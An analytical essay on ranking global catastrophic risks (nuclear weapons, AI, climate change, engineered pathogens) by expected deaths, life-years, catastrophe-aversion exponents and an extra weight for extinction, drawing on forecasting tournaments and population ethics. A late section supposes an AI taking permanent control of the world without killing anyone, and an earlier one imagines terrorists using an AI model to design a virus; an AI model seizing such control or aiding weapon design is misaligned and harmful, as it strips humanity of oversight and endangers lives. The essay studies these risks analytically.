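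Converting deaths to life-years matters most for climate change. Heat is especially dangerous to older people, while extinction would kill people of every age, who have about 40 years left on average. If each victim of AI or nuclear war loses 40 years and each victim of heat loses 10, nuclear weapons account for 3.4 billion lost life-years, AI for 2.6 billion and climate change for 0.8 billion. Climate change then falls from nearly tied for first to well below AI. It would stay above AI only if its victims lost more than about 32 years each.

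Measuring harm in life-years is an ethical choice. One argument for it is that death takes more from a 20-year-old than from an 85-year-old. But it also gives less weight to saving people who have few healthy years left because of disability or poverty. The table uses the same life expectancy for every country, which avoids part of this problem because a child's death in Chad then counts as much as one in Japan.

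### The choice of end date

The ranking also depends on the year in which the count ends. Hadshar gives superforecasters' odds for 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100. For climate change, Bressler projects about 100,000 deaths a year until warming passes 2°C, which happens shortly before 2050 in the high-emissions scenario. The table gives expected deaths in millions. It omits engineered pathogens because the tournament has no comparable forecasts for the earlier dates.

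| Count ends in | Nuclear weapons | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 | 0.2 | about 1 |
| 2050 | 37 | 16 | about 3 |
| 2100 | 84 | 65 | 83 |

Climate change ranks above AI in 2030, below it in 2050 and above it again in 2100. In 2022, the forecasters thought AI could do little damage before 2030.

In Bressler's high-emissions scenario, climate change kills 4.6 million people a year by 2100, while the superforecasters' odds for 2050 to 2100 imply about a million deaths a year each from AI and nuclear weapons. If those rates continued, counting deaths for another 20 years would put climate change far ahead.

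Counting only deaths up to 2100 gives a death in 2099 full weight and a death in 2101 none. Forecasters have a practical reason to set a cutoff, because their estimates become less accurate further into the future. That uncertainty justifies wider margins of error for later deaths, but it does not make those deaths matter less.

### Deaths with more than one cause

If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed a billion people, the deaths could be counted under AI, under pandemics or, as in Samotsvety's list, under both. Some of the disasters that the tournament's forecasters imagined may also appear in two rows.

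The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much AI adds to the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. On those figures, four-fifths of the 1.5% risk would come from AI, in the sense that it would disappear without those capabilities.

Moving deaths from one row to another can change the order. If all 17 million expected deaths from engineered pathogens were counted under AI, AI's total would rise to 82 million, almost level with climate change and nuclear weapons. If AI triggered wars that caused more than about 11% of the expected nuclear deaths, counting those deaths under AI would put it ahead of nuclear weapons. Climate change would then be first, because the nuclear total would fall to 75 million.

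The right method depends on the purpose. A table that adds up to a world total must count each death only once. Someone deciding what to prevent should ask how many lives removing each cause would save. By that test, all 1 billion deaths from the virus count toward AI if the terrorists could not have designed it without AI. They also all count toward weak control of laboratories if the terrorists could not have made the virus without a careless supplier. Both counts are useful, but adding them would give 2 billion deaths from an event that killed 1 billion.

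### Thresholds that combine deaths and money

Many harms involve no deaths, so comparing them with lethal ones requires a common scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 272 AI experts that Axios covered, used a five-point scale of severity. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

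The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if society and companies took no additional measures. They estimated that five, including weapons and unemployment, would remain above 10% with practical safety measures.

Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, which would be a very low value for a life. Bressler's main calculation values a year of life at four times a person's average yearly consumption. If a death takes away 40 years of life, $100,000 would be right for someone who consumes about $625 of goods and services a year, far below the world average.

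But the scale does not have to imply that price, because a threshold only sets a minimum for each kind of harm. A hospital might admit anyone with a broken hip or a fever above 40°C without claiming that the two are equally bad. The lower levels of the scale confirm that its steps are not prices, since nobody would design prices that made the value of a life rise and fall from level to level. The upper limits for "severe" harm are a million deaths and $10 billion, which would make a death worth $10,000. For "substantial" harm, they are 99 casualties and $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

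Ranking risks by the study's results would treat a 10% chance of losing $100 billion the same as a 10% chance of losing a million lives. The percentages cannot be used to calculate expected deaths, because nobody knows how much of each percentage comes from outcomes in which people die. They also cannot be added together to give a total for AI. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against this because the categories overlap.

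### Deaths that happen together

Counting every death equally treats one disaster that kills a million people as no worse than a million accidents that kill one person each, but some people think the single disaster is worse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, for the one whose possible death tolls vary less. The paper uses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which one problem will certainly kill 200 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected toll is 200 in both cases, but Sunstein would give priority to the second, because losing 200 million people would do more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200.

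The score can reflect this by raising each death toll to a power before multiplying it by its probability. With an exponent of 1, the score is the expected number of deaths. An exponent above 1 gives large tolls more weight relative to small ones, and an exponent below 1 gives them less. The table shows the scores for four exponents, using the superforecasters' probabilities and treating the 83 million climate deaths as one event.

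| Exponent | Doubling the toll makes it worse by a factor of | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1.8 | Climate, nuclear, AI, engineered pathogens |
| 1 | 2 | Nuclear, climate, AI, engineered pathogens |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | Nuclear, AI, climate, engineered pathogens |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | AI, nuclear, engineered pathogens, climate |

Raising death tolls to the power of 1.5 produces Maya's order without any extra weight for extinction. AI passes nuclear weapons at an exponent of about 1.4, which makes 8 billion deaths seven times as bad as 2 billion, instead of four times. Climate change falls even faster as the exponent rises if its deaths count as many small events instead of one large one.

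Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that someone who wants to spread risk fairly between people may have to reject catastrophe aversion. Suppose a danger threatens two people, Rosa and Karim, and a government can choose among four ways to distribute the risk between them, each with an expected toll of one death.

| Option | Rosa's risk | Karim's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
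|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa is the victim | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A coin toss picks the victim | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shared fate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Most people would think it fairer to give Rosa and Karim independent 50% risks of death than to have Rosa die for certain. But the fairer option creates a 25% chance that both die. Let f(1) be how bad one death is and f(2) how bad two deaths are. The expected badness is f(1) if Rosa dies for certain and ½ f(1) + ¼ f(2) if both face the risk. The shared risk is therefore better only if f(2) is less than twice f(1), which means that two deaths in one event are less bad than two deaths in separate events. Catastrophe aversion requires f(2) to be more than twice f(1).

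The conflict also arises with less extreme risks. Suppose Rosa's risk is 30% and Karim's is 10%, and the government evens them out to 20% each. If the risks are independent, the chance that both die rises from 3% to 4%, while the chance that exactly one dies falls from 34% to 32%. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.4. Evening out independent risks always makes the worst outcome more likely, so a catastrophe-averse government would leave the unfair difference in place.

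Keeney's proof applies to scores that depend only on the number of deaths. Tossing a coin to choose the victim avoids the conflict, because Rosa and Karim face the same risk and cannot both die. But such a score is the same whether the government tosses a coin or picks Rosa, since exactly one person dies either way. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Robert Winkler later distinguished fairness in the risks people face beforehand from fairness in who ends up dead. The coin toss is fair only in the first sense, because one person dies and the other lives. Having them live or die together is fair in both senses, but it is also the most catastrophic option.

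No rule for evaluating risks can satisfy every attractive idea of fairness. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989), by Peter Fishburn and Philip Straffin, works out which principles are compatible. Rheinberger and Treich point out that their definition of a more catastrophic risk closely resembles Fishburn and Rakesh Sarin's definition of a fairer distribution of outcomes. A risk in which people live or die together can therefore be seen as either more catastrophic or more equal.

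Governments dealing with real risks can rarely choose freely among four options. Reducing the chance of nuclear war, for instance, usually makes everyone safer, and Keeney's result is not an argument against doing so. The result matters more for decisions about where to place a danger, such as whether to put several hazardous laboratories near one city or spread them over a country.

### What people prefer when asked

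Surveys give little support to the idea that the public is catastrophe averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on choices about lives. Thirteen point towards accepting catastrophes, meaning that people preferred the risk with the wider spread of possible death tolls. Three point towards aversion and three are mixed.

In one of the studies, researchers asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Only 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In another, 53 people had to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders, either by giving everyone a small dose or by giving half of them a full dose and the rest nothing. All but one chose equal doses, although this made very high and very low death tolls more likely. They gave almost the same answers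 when asked which option was fairer, so fairness probably explains the choice better than a preference for catastrophes does.

The results change with the wording and the participants. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, published in 1982 by Max Hammerton and colleagues, found that most participants were catastrophe averse. Of 118 people, 100 would sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others rather than expose each of the 100 to a separate 1% risk. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the separate risks. In a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the safe option when the choices were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when they were described as deaths.

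These findings are a poor guide to events that kill billions. Most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the 0.84 in the table of exponents comes from a survey about road accidents. People also find it hard to feel the difference between very large numbers. If someone feels less than ten times as much distress at 1,000 deaths as at 100, the reason may be a limit of human emotion rather than a considered belief that the later deaths matter less.

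The better arguments for catastrophe aversion concern how the number of people who die together affects the survivors. The US president and vice president do not travel together because the country would struggle to replace both at once. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four, by contrast, should fly together. If one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, flying together leaves each person's risk unchanged but almost removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

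A disaster that kills 2 billion people could also destroy governments, hospitals and food supplies, which would cause further deaths. The estimated toll should include those deaths, so giving the original 2 billion extra weight because of them would count the same harm twice. The case for giving deaths extra weight just because they happen at the same time is therefore weak, but it is still reasonable to add a separate term for losses that a death count cannot include, such as the end of a culture.

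### Whether to count every death equally

There is a strong argument for counting all deaths equally. A risk's expected deaths divided by the world's population is the average person's chance of dying from it. On the superforecasters' odds, this is about 1.1% for nuclear weapons and 0.8% for AI. If you did not know your age, income or country, and wanted only to avoid being killed, you would rank the risks by expected deaths. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, in which people choose without knowing who they will be, to argue for adding up everyone's well-being equally.

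Counting every death equally also makes the result easy to check. Anyone who doubts the total for AI can change one probability or one death toll and recalculate. Using life-years, DALYs or an exponent adds assumptions to dispute, and someone who dislikes a result can often reverse it by choosing a different, reasonable-looking setting.

However, people care about more than their chance of being killed. The count leaves out injury, hunger, grief and loss of freedom among survivors. If heat brings forward a 90-year-old's peaceful death by a few months, that death counts as much as the death of a healthy child. The count also leaves out whether the victims already had much worse lives than other people.

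The largest omission from an equal count of deaths is the effect of extinction on future generations. By that count, the deaths of all 8 billion people are exactly four times as bad as the deaths of 2 billion, even though 6 billion people would survive in the second case and could have descendants.

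## How much extra weight extinction gets

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Derek Parfit* explains that the disagreement is over how much worse. Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% is greater. He thought the difference between the two wars is greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

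A count of deaths supports the majority. Of today's 8 billion people, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion, and the larger one only 80 million more. To agree with Parfit, one has to give extinction an extra weight, K, large enough that 80 million plus K exceeds 7.92 billion. K must therefore be above 7.84 billion.

### Break-even values in the running example

On the superforecasters' odds, AI scores 65.4 million plus 0.38% of K, and nuclear weapons score 84.4 million plus 0.074% of K. The two scores are equal when K is about 6.2 billion, which means extinction counts as 14.2 billion deaths, or about 1.8 times the deaths it causes. AI passes climate change at a lower K, about 4.6 billion. Anyone who shares Parfit's judgment about the two wars and counts deaths equally must therefore rank AI first. The table gives scores in millions.

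| K | AI | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 84 | 83 | 17 |
| 8 billion | 96 | 90 | 83 | 17 |
| 100 billion | 445 | 158 | 83 | 27 |
| 1 trillion | 3,865 | 824 | 83 | 117 |

Maya's full order, which puts climate change last, requires a much larger K. Engineered pathogens have only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, so they do not rank above climate change until K reaches 664 billion.

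The break-even between AI and nuclear weapons also depends on the assumption that a catastrophe with survivors kills 2 billion people. The break-even rises to about 13 billion if the toll is 3 billion and falls to zero if the toll is 1.1 billion.

The simulation by Madhav and colleagues implies 185 million expected deaths from natural pandemics. On that estimate, AI ranks above natural pandemics only if K is more than about 32 billion, or about 37 billion if engineered pathogens are counted too. If large natural pandemics are only as frequent as the superforecasters thought, the threshold for all pandemics together is less than 5 billion.

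AI ranks first under the experts' odds even when K is zero, so a larger K only increases its lead. Below AI, engineered pathogens rank above nuclear weapons once K exceeds about 16 billion, because the biologists gave extinction a higher probability than the nuclear specialists did.

So far we have assumed that climate change has zero chance of causing extinction. That is probably false, so the next table uses small positive probabilities instead.

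| Chance that climate change causes extinction by 2100 | AI passes climate change when K is | Engineered pathogens pass climate change when K is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 billion | 664 billion |
| 0.001% | 4.7 billion | 740 billion |
| 0.01% | 5.0 billion | Never |
| 0.1% | 9.1 billion | Never |

AI's position in the ranking is fairly secure, since climate change would need a 0.38% chance of causing extinction to stay ahead of AI at every K. Climate change's position at the bottom of Maya's list is much less secure. When K is very large, the ranking follows the probabilities of extinction, and a chance above 0.01% would put climate change above engineered pathogens. At 0.1%, it would also stay above nuclear weapons at every K, but nobody has good evidence about probabilities this small.

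### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about public opinion. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who gave the expected order, 83% of the main British group, then said which gap was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the gap between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

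Other participants saw one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and in a fourth, they were told that survivors' descendants would live without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

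| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose main cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

If participants counted every death equally, those who found extinction uniquely bad must have judged 1.6 billion deaths plus K to be worse than 6.4 billion deaths, which requires a K above 4.8 billion. Most people who answered the basic question did not find extinction uniquely bad, so their answers imply a K below 4.8 billion. With K that low, nuclear weapons still rank above AI on the superforecasters' odds.

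Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and forget the long term unless someone mentions it. The results fit that explanation, and participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the variations all encouraged people to find extinction uniquely bad, and none tested whether describing a future worse than the present would lower the percentages. In a separate American sample, participants expected the future to be only about as good as today, so the utopian version shows how people would judge the loss of a better future than they expect.

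The US and student samples were the team's own replications. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked different questions about extinction in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad. When asked only about extinction, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transportation.

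The median American in the study put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In an experiment, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability they required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over health care or education than other participants did. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change priorities either. Because these opinions depend so much on the question, we can't use them to set K reliably and have to justify its value by argument.

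### What a future person counts for

The most common argument for a large K is that extinction prevents future people from having good lives. How much that matters depends on one's view in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

Suppose ten people live in an isolated village. Each has had 40 good years and can expect 40 more, and a good year counts as one unit of well-being. If the village continues, 90 more people will be born, each with a life worth 100 units. Then an illness makes all ten villagers sterile. Nobody dies early, but the 90 will never be born. K for the village is the number of early deaths that would be as bad as losing those 90 lives, with each early death counted as a loss of 40 units.

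In the table, F is the number of future people, w is the well-being in each of their lives, and L is what a person loses by dying early. M is the number of people who live whether or not the village has a future, and a is their average well-being.

| View | K | K for the village |
|---|---|---|
| Total | F × w / L | 225 |
| Critical-level, with the level c at 60 | F × (w − c) / L | 90 |
| Average | Between F × (w − a) / L × M / (M + F) and F × (w − a) / L | 4.5 to 45 |
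| Strict person-affecting | 0 | 0 |

The total view adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. The 90 lost lives contain 9,000 units of well-being, as much as 225 early deaths take away. On this view, K grows in direct proportion to the number of future people, so it is astronomically large if that number is.

It also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views avoid this by subtracting a set level from each person's well-being. At a level of 60, each future villager adds 40 units instead of 100. But adding a person with a life worth 50 then makes the world worse, even if that person is glad to be alive. If the critical level is higher than future people's well-being, K is negative and, setting aside the deaths, extinction is a benefit.

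On the average view, a world is better if the average life in it is better. The village's average is 98 if the 90 are born and 80 if they are not, a loss of 18. If they are not born, one early death among the last ten villagers lowers the average by 4, so the lost future is as bad as 4.5 such deaths. If the 90 are born, the same death lowers the average by only 0.4, and the lost future is as bad as 45 deaths. This view gives no single K because the harm of a death depends on how many other people ever live.

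Strict person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The 90 never exist, so the loss of their lives is worse for nobody and K is zero. Parfit (2017) considered principles of this kind "deeply mistaken". These principles imply that it would not be worse if everyone chose to have no children and human history ended, even though our successors might achieve a great deal over the next million or billion years.

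This reason for setting K to zero also bears on the climate row, because much of Bressler's projected toll falls late in the century. Someone who dies of heat at 80 in 2090 is already alive, but a child who dies in the same heat wave has not been born yet. A large change in energy policy would alter who meets whom and which children are born, so that particular child might never have existed without the warming. On a strict person-affecting view, it is then hard to explain why the warming was bad for the child. Jonas can avoid the problem by counting the deaths of whoever ends up existing, but he then needs a reason to count future people's deaths and ignore their chance to live.

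### Why the average view can still favor survival

Tarsney and Thomas (2022) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average view can care about future people without letting their numbers dominate only if the "background population" is small. This population is everyone whose existence and well-being stay the same whatever we choose.

In the village example, suppose 99,990 creatures with an average well-being of zero lived before the ten villagers. The 90 future people, at 100 units each, now raise the average by about 0.09, and one early death lowers it by about 0.0004. The lost future is therefore as bad as roughly 225 deaths, the same as on the total view. The background population is so large that neither the future villagers nor the early deaths change the denominator much, so only the units they add or remove matter. In general, the average view then behaves like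 a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average well-being.

The real background population is very large. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at about 100 billion. If animals count, a cautious estimate is that 660 million billion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Scaling each animal down for its lifespan and number of brain cells, using mice to represent all non-human mammals, still leaves the equivalent of 23 trillion humans.

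They apply this to a choice between improving present lives and making survival more likely. In their example, 10 billion people are alive now, survival has a 50% chance, and survival would lead to 100 million billion future people with good lives. Society can raise present people's well-being by half or use the resources to reduce the risk of extinction. With no background population, an average utilitarian should choose to reduce the risk only if doing so raises the probability of survival by at least 25 percentage points. With a background population of 10 trillion at zero well-being, an increase in that probability of about 1 in 8,000 is enough. With a background population a thousand times as large as the future population, an increase of 1 in 40 million is enough.

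An average utilitarian could object that the average should leave out people and animals whose lives we can no longer affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people with identical values and information to work against each other, because each leaves out different lives.

The result still depends on guesses about how well the background population has fared. If most wild animals have lives slightly worse than no life at all, adding humans with good lives greatly raises the average. If the universe is full of happier aliens, adding humans lowers the average, which makes K negative.

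### How long humanity would otherwise survive

To turn the total view into a K for the running example, suppose the population stays at 8 billion, every year of life is equally good, and each victim of extinction loses 40 years. If humanity would otherwise have lasted H more years, extinction costs 8 billion × H years of life. The deaths themselves account for 8 billion × 40 of those years, and K covers the rest:

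K = 8 billion × (H − 40) / 40

The break-even of 6.2 billion corresponds to an H of 71 years, so on the total view, AI ranks above nuclear weapons if humanity could otherwise expect to survive longer than that.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the risk of extinction is very high should expect a short future, and so should value survival less. If the annual risk is constant, the expected number of years until extinction is one divided by that risk.

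| Annual risk of extinction | Risk per century | Expected survival | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 100 years | 12 billion |
| 0.2% | 18% | 500 years | 92 billion |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 years | 2 trillion |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1 million years | 200 trillion |

Thorstad calculates, in centuries, the value of reducing the risk in this century alone. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, forever. Surviving this century is then worth five centuries in expectation, counting this one. Halving this century's risk to 10% makes survival 10 percentage points more likely, which is worth half a century. If the risk is only 2% per century, survival is worth 50 centuries, but halving this century's risk makes it just one percentage point more likely, so the gain is again half a century. When the risk is higher, halving it increases the chance of survival more, but the expected future is proportionally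 shorter, so the two effects cancel.

If each century is better than the last, survival is worth more, but its value also falls faster as the assumed risk rises. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one. Removing a tenth of this century's extinction risk is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%.

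Three economists in Taiwan reached the same limit in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), which estimates the benefit of halving all human-caused extinction risks from 2026 to 2125. They converted published guesses into annual extinction risks of about 0.07% to 1.5%. One guess was the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that civilization will collapse by 2100, which they treated as a chance of extinction. Across that range, halving the risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. With a steady population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion years of life, equivalent to 7 to 10 billion deaths if each loses 40 years of life.

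The gain is nearly the same whether the economists cap humanity's future at 10,000 years or 1.6 million. In Thorstad's terms, halving the risk for one century can add at most half a century. The article's life-year figures are more reliable than its money values, which it gives as two incompatible ranges, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion. Multiplying the life-years by the article's figure for world output per person, $13,138, gives roughly $3,900 to $5,400 trillion.

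Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to astronomical values of K, but it does not restore the ranking by deaths. On the total view, K falls below 6.2 billion only if the risk of extinction exceeds about 1.4% per year, or 76% per century. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. If that rate of risk continued forever, humanity would last about 7,800 years on average and K would be about 1.5 trillion, enough to produce Maya's full order.

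Defenders of larger values reply that the risk will not stay constant. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in unusual danger while its technology outpaces its ability to manage it, but will be much safer afterwards. Humanity could then have a very long future even if this century is dangerous. Thorstad accepts this reasoning but shows that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the perils last. If the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last fifty.

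Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more cooperative. Thorstad answers that even complete unity among nations would not be enough. A country with 5% of the world's population might take extinction twenty times as seriously if it cared about everyone, but the hypothesis requires a far larger increase.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more precise reason for optimism. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so a society that allocates its resources well eventually spends enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system built to deflect asteroids could also direct them at Earth. And countries have an incentive to leave safety spending to others.

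These objections show that the hypothesis lacks strong support, but they don't refute it. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the perils by managing the other risks. Someone who expects AI either to destroy humanity soon or to make it secure has a reason to accept a short time of perils, and therefore a very large K.

### Discounting the future

Economists often give benefits less weight the later they arrive. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts about a nineteenth as much as a death today. Discounting shrinks K quickly. If humanity would otherwise last indefinitely with 8 billion people, and everyone alive today has 40 years left, K at a discount rate of δ is 8 billion / ((1 + δ)^40 − 1).

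| Annual discount rate | K |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16 billion |
| 2% | 6.6 billion |
| 3% | 3.5 billion |
| 7% | 0.6 billion |

A government that discounts at 3% a year would therefore give extinction less extra weight than AI needs to rank above nuclear weapons. Applying the same discount rate to the scores would also lower them. Climate change's score would fall most because its deaths come late, and AI's would fall more than nuclear weapons' because the superforecasters expected more of AI's risk to come after 2050.

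The Taiwanese economists used no discounting in their main calculation because they hold that all generations matter equally. When they tested discounting, rates above 0.0001% a year produced negative benefits at some levels of risk. They attribute this partly to the model's 1.6-million-year horizon and its requirement that extinction happen within that time. The negative numbers result from a defect in the model, so they are not an argument against discounting.

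The better argument against discounting is that the usual reasons for it do not apply to lives. Money in the bank earns interest, so a dollar today can buy more than a dollar's worth of safety later, but a life in 2126 does not become less valuable because it is far away. A pure preference for the present is common but hard to defend to the people who will live later. The chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy a benefit is a good reason to discount it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how extinction risk and individual mortality affect people's patience. It finds that extinction risk always makes people less patient, while having children can at least partly offset the effect of individual mortality. But a K based on expected survival already includes extinction risk, so discounting for it would count it twice.

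### The case for spending more with K at zero

The dispute over K matters less for government budgets than for rankings. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount of money that preventing one expected death is worth. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk.

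They consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- Such an event would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
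- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If the VSL is also set at $11.8 million and the discount rate at 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

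The weak point of the calculation is the reduction in risk, which rests on their judgment. The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points per decade. They put the total risk at 1.85% per decade, based mainly on Ord's estimates, so a reduction of that size seems easy. It looks harder if the superforecasters are right that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1%. If only extinction-level events killed 5 billion people, that would mean a risk of about 0.13% per decade, and the package would have to remove nearly half of it. However, the calculation leaves out smaller disasters and everyone outside the United States. The pandemic measures could pay for themselves just by making Covid-sized outbreaks less likely. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion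 a year, more than those measures cost.

K matters when a measure does little for people alive today. A remote shelter that would let a thousand people survive and rebuild is worth at most a thousand lives if K is zero, but it could be worth billions of lives if K is large. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend only as much on such shelters as citizens are willing to pay. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

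### Disempowerment without deaths

The formula gives no points to an AI that takes permanent control of the world without killing anyone. Surveys of AI researchers treat this outcome as comparable to extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Shulman and Thornley report a median answer of 5% in an earlier survey that asked about the same combination. That figure does not separate outcomes that involve deaths from those that involve none.

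Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also count survival in a permanently and drastically worse state as an existential risk. They expect people to hand decisions to AI because slow human judgment would put companies and countries at a disadvantage, and they expect this to be irreversible. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to develop such AI at all. That result can reverse if extra wealth can improve people's lives without limit, because the possible gains from AI can then outweigh the risk.

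One way to weight disempowerment is to compare it with early deaths. Suppose a takeover killed nobody but left everyone alive today a quarter worse off for the rest of their lives. Each person would lose the equivalent of 10 of their 40 remaining years, so for 8 billion people the loss would equal 2 billion deaths. When K is zero, AI has 19 million fewer expected deaths than nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' odds. A 1% chance of this takeover would add the equivalent of 20 million deaths to AI's total and put it first. AI can therefore rank as the worst risk even on a person-affecting view, because the people who would lose control already exist.

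Including future generations makes population ethics matter again. If each future life would have been worth 80 units and disempowerment reduces it to 60, then on the total view that loss is a quarter as bad as those people never existing. With a critical level of 60, the loss is as bad as extinction, because lives worth 60 units add no value. If the takeover made future lives worth less than zero, it would be worse than extinction on both views. Nuclear war and climate change could also lead to lasting tyranny, so a fair comparison would add a similar term to every row.

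### Which values of K can be defended

The table gives values of K for the main positions. For the critical-level view, it assumes that future lives are worth 80 units and that the critical level is 60.

| Premises | K | Worst of the four risks, superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on particular people matter | 0 | Nuclear weapons, barely ahead of climate change |
| Critical-level view, annual extinction risk of 0.2% | 23 billion | AI |
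| Total view, annual extinction risk of 0.2% | 92 billion | AI |
| Total view, superforecasters' risk continues forever | 1.5 trillion | AI |
| Total view, 10 million billion future lives | 20 million billion | AI |

The number of lives in the last row comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Schubert and colleagues quote him calling it conservative. It holds only if the time of perils ends soon, and nobody has shown that it will. A K that large also makes everything else in the comparison irrelevant, including billions of deaths, so it needs better evidence than the other values do.

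An extra weight of zero is coherent for someone who accepts a strict person-affecting view and its consequences, including that a voluntary end to human history would be no loss. Anyone who believes that future lives add value and that humanity can expect to last at least another century can justify a weight from about 10 billion to a few trillion. Small positive weights, between zero and 6.2 billion, are harder to justify. They follow from a discount rate above about 2%, a critical level just below the quality of future lives, or an expectation that humanity will die out within about 70 years anyway.

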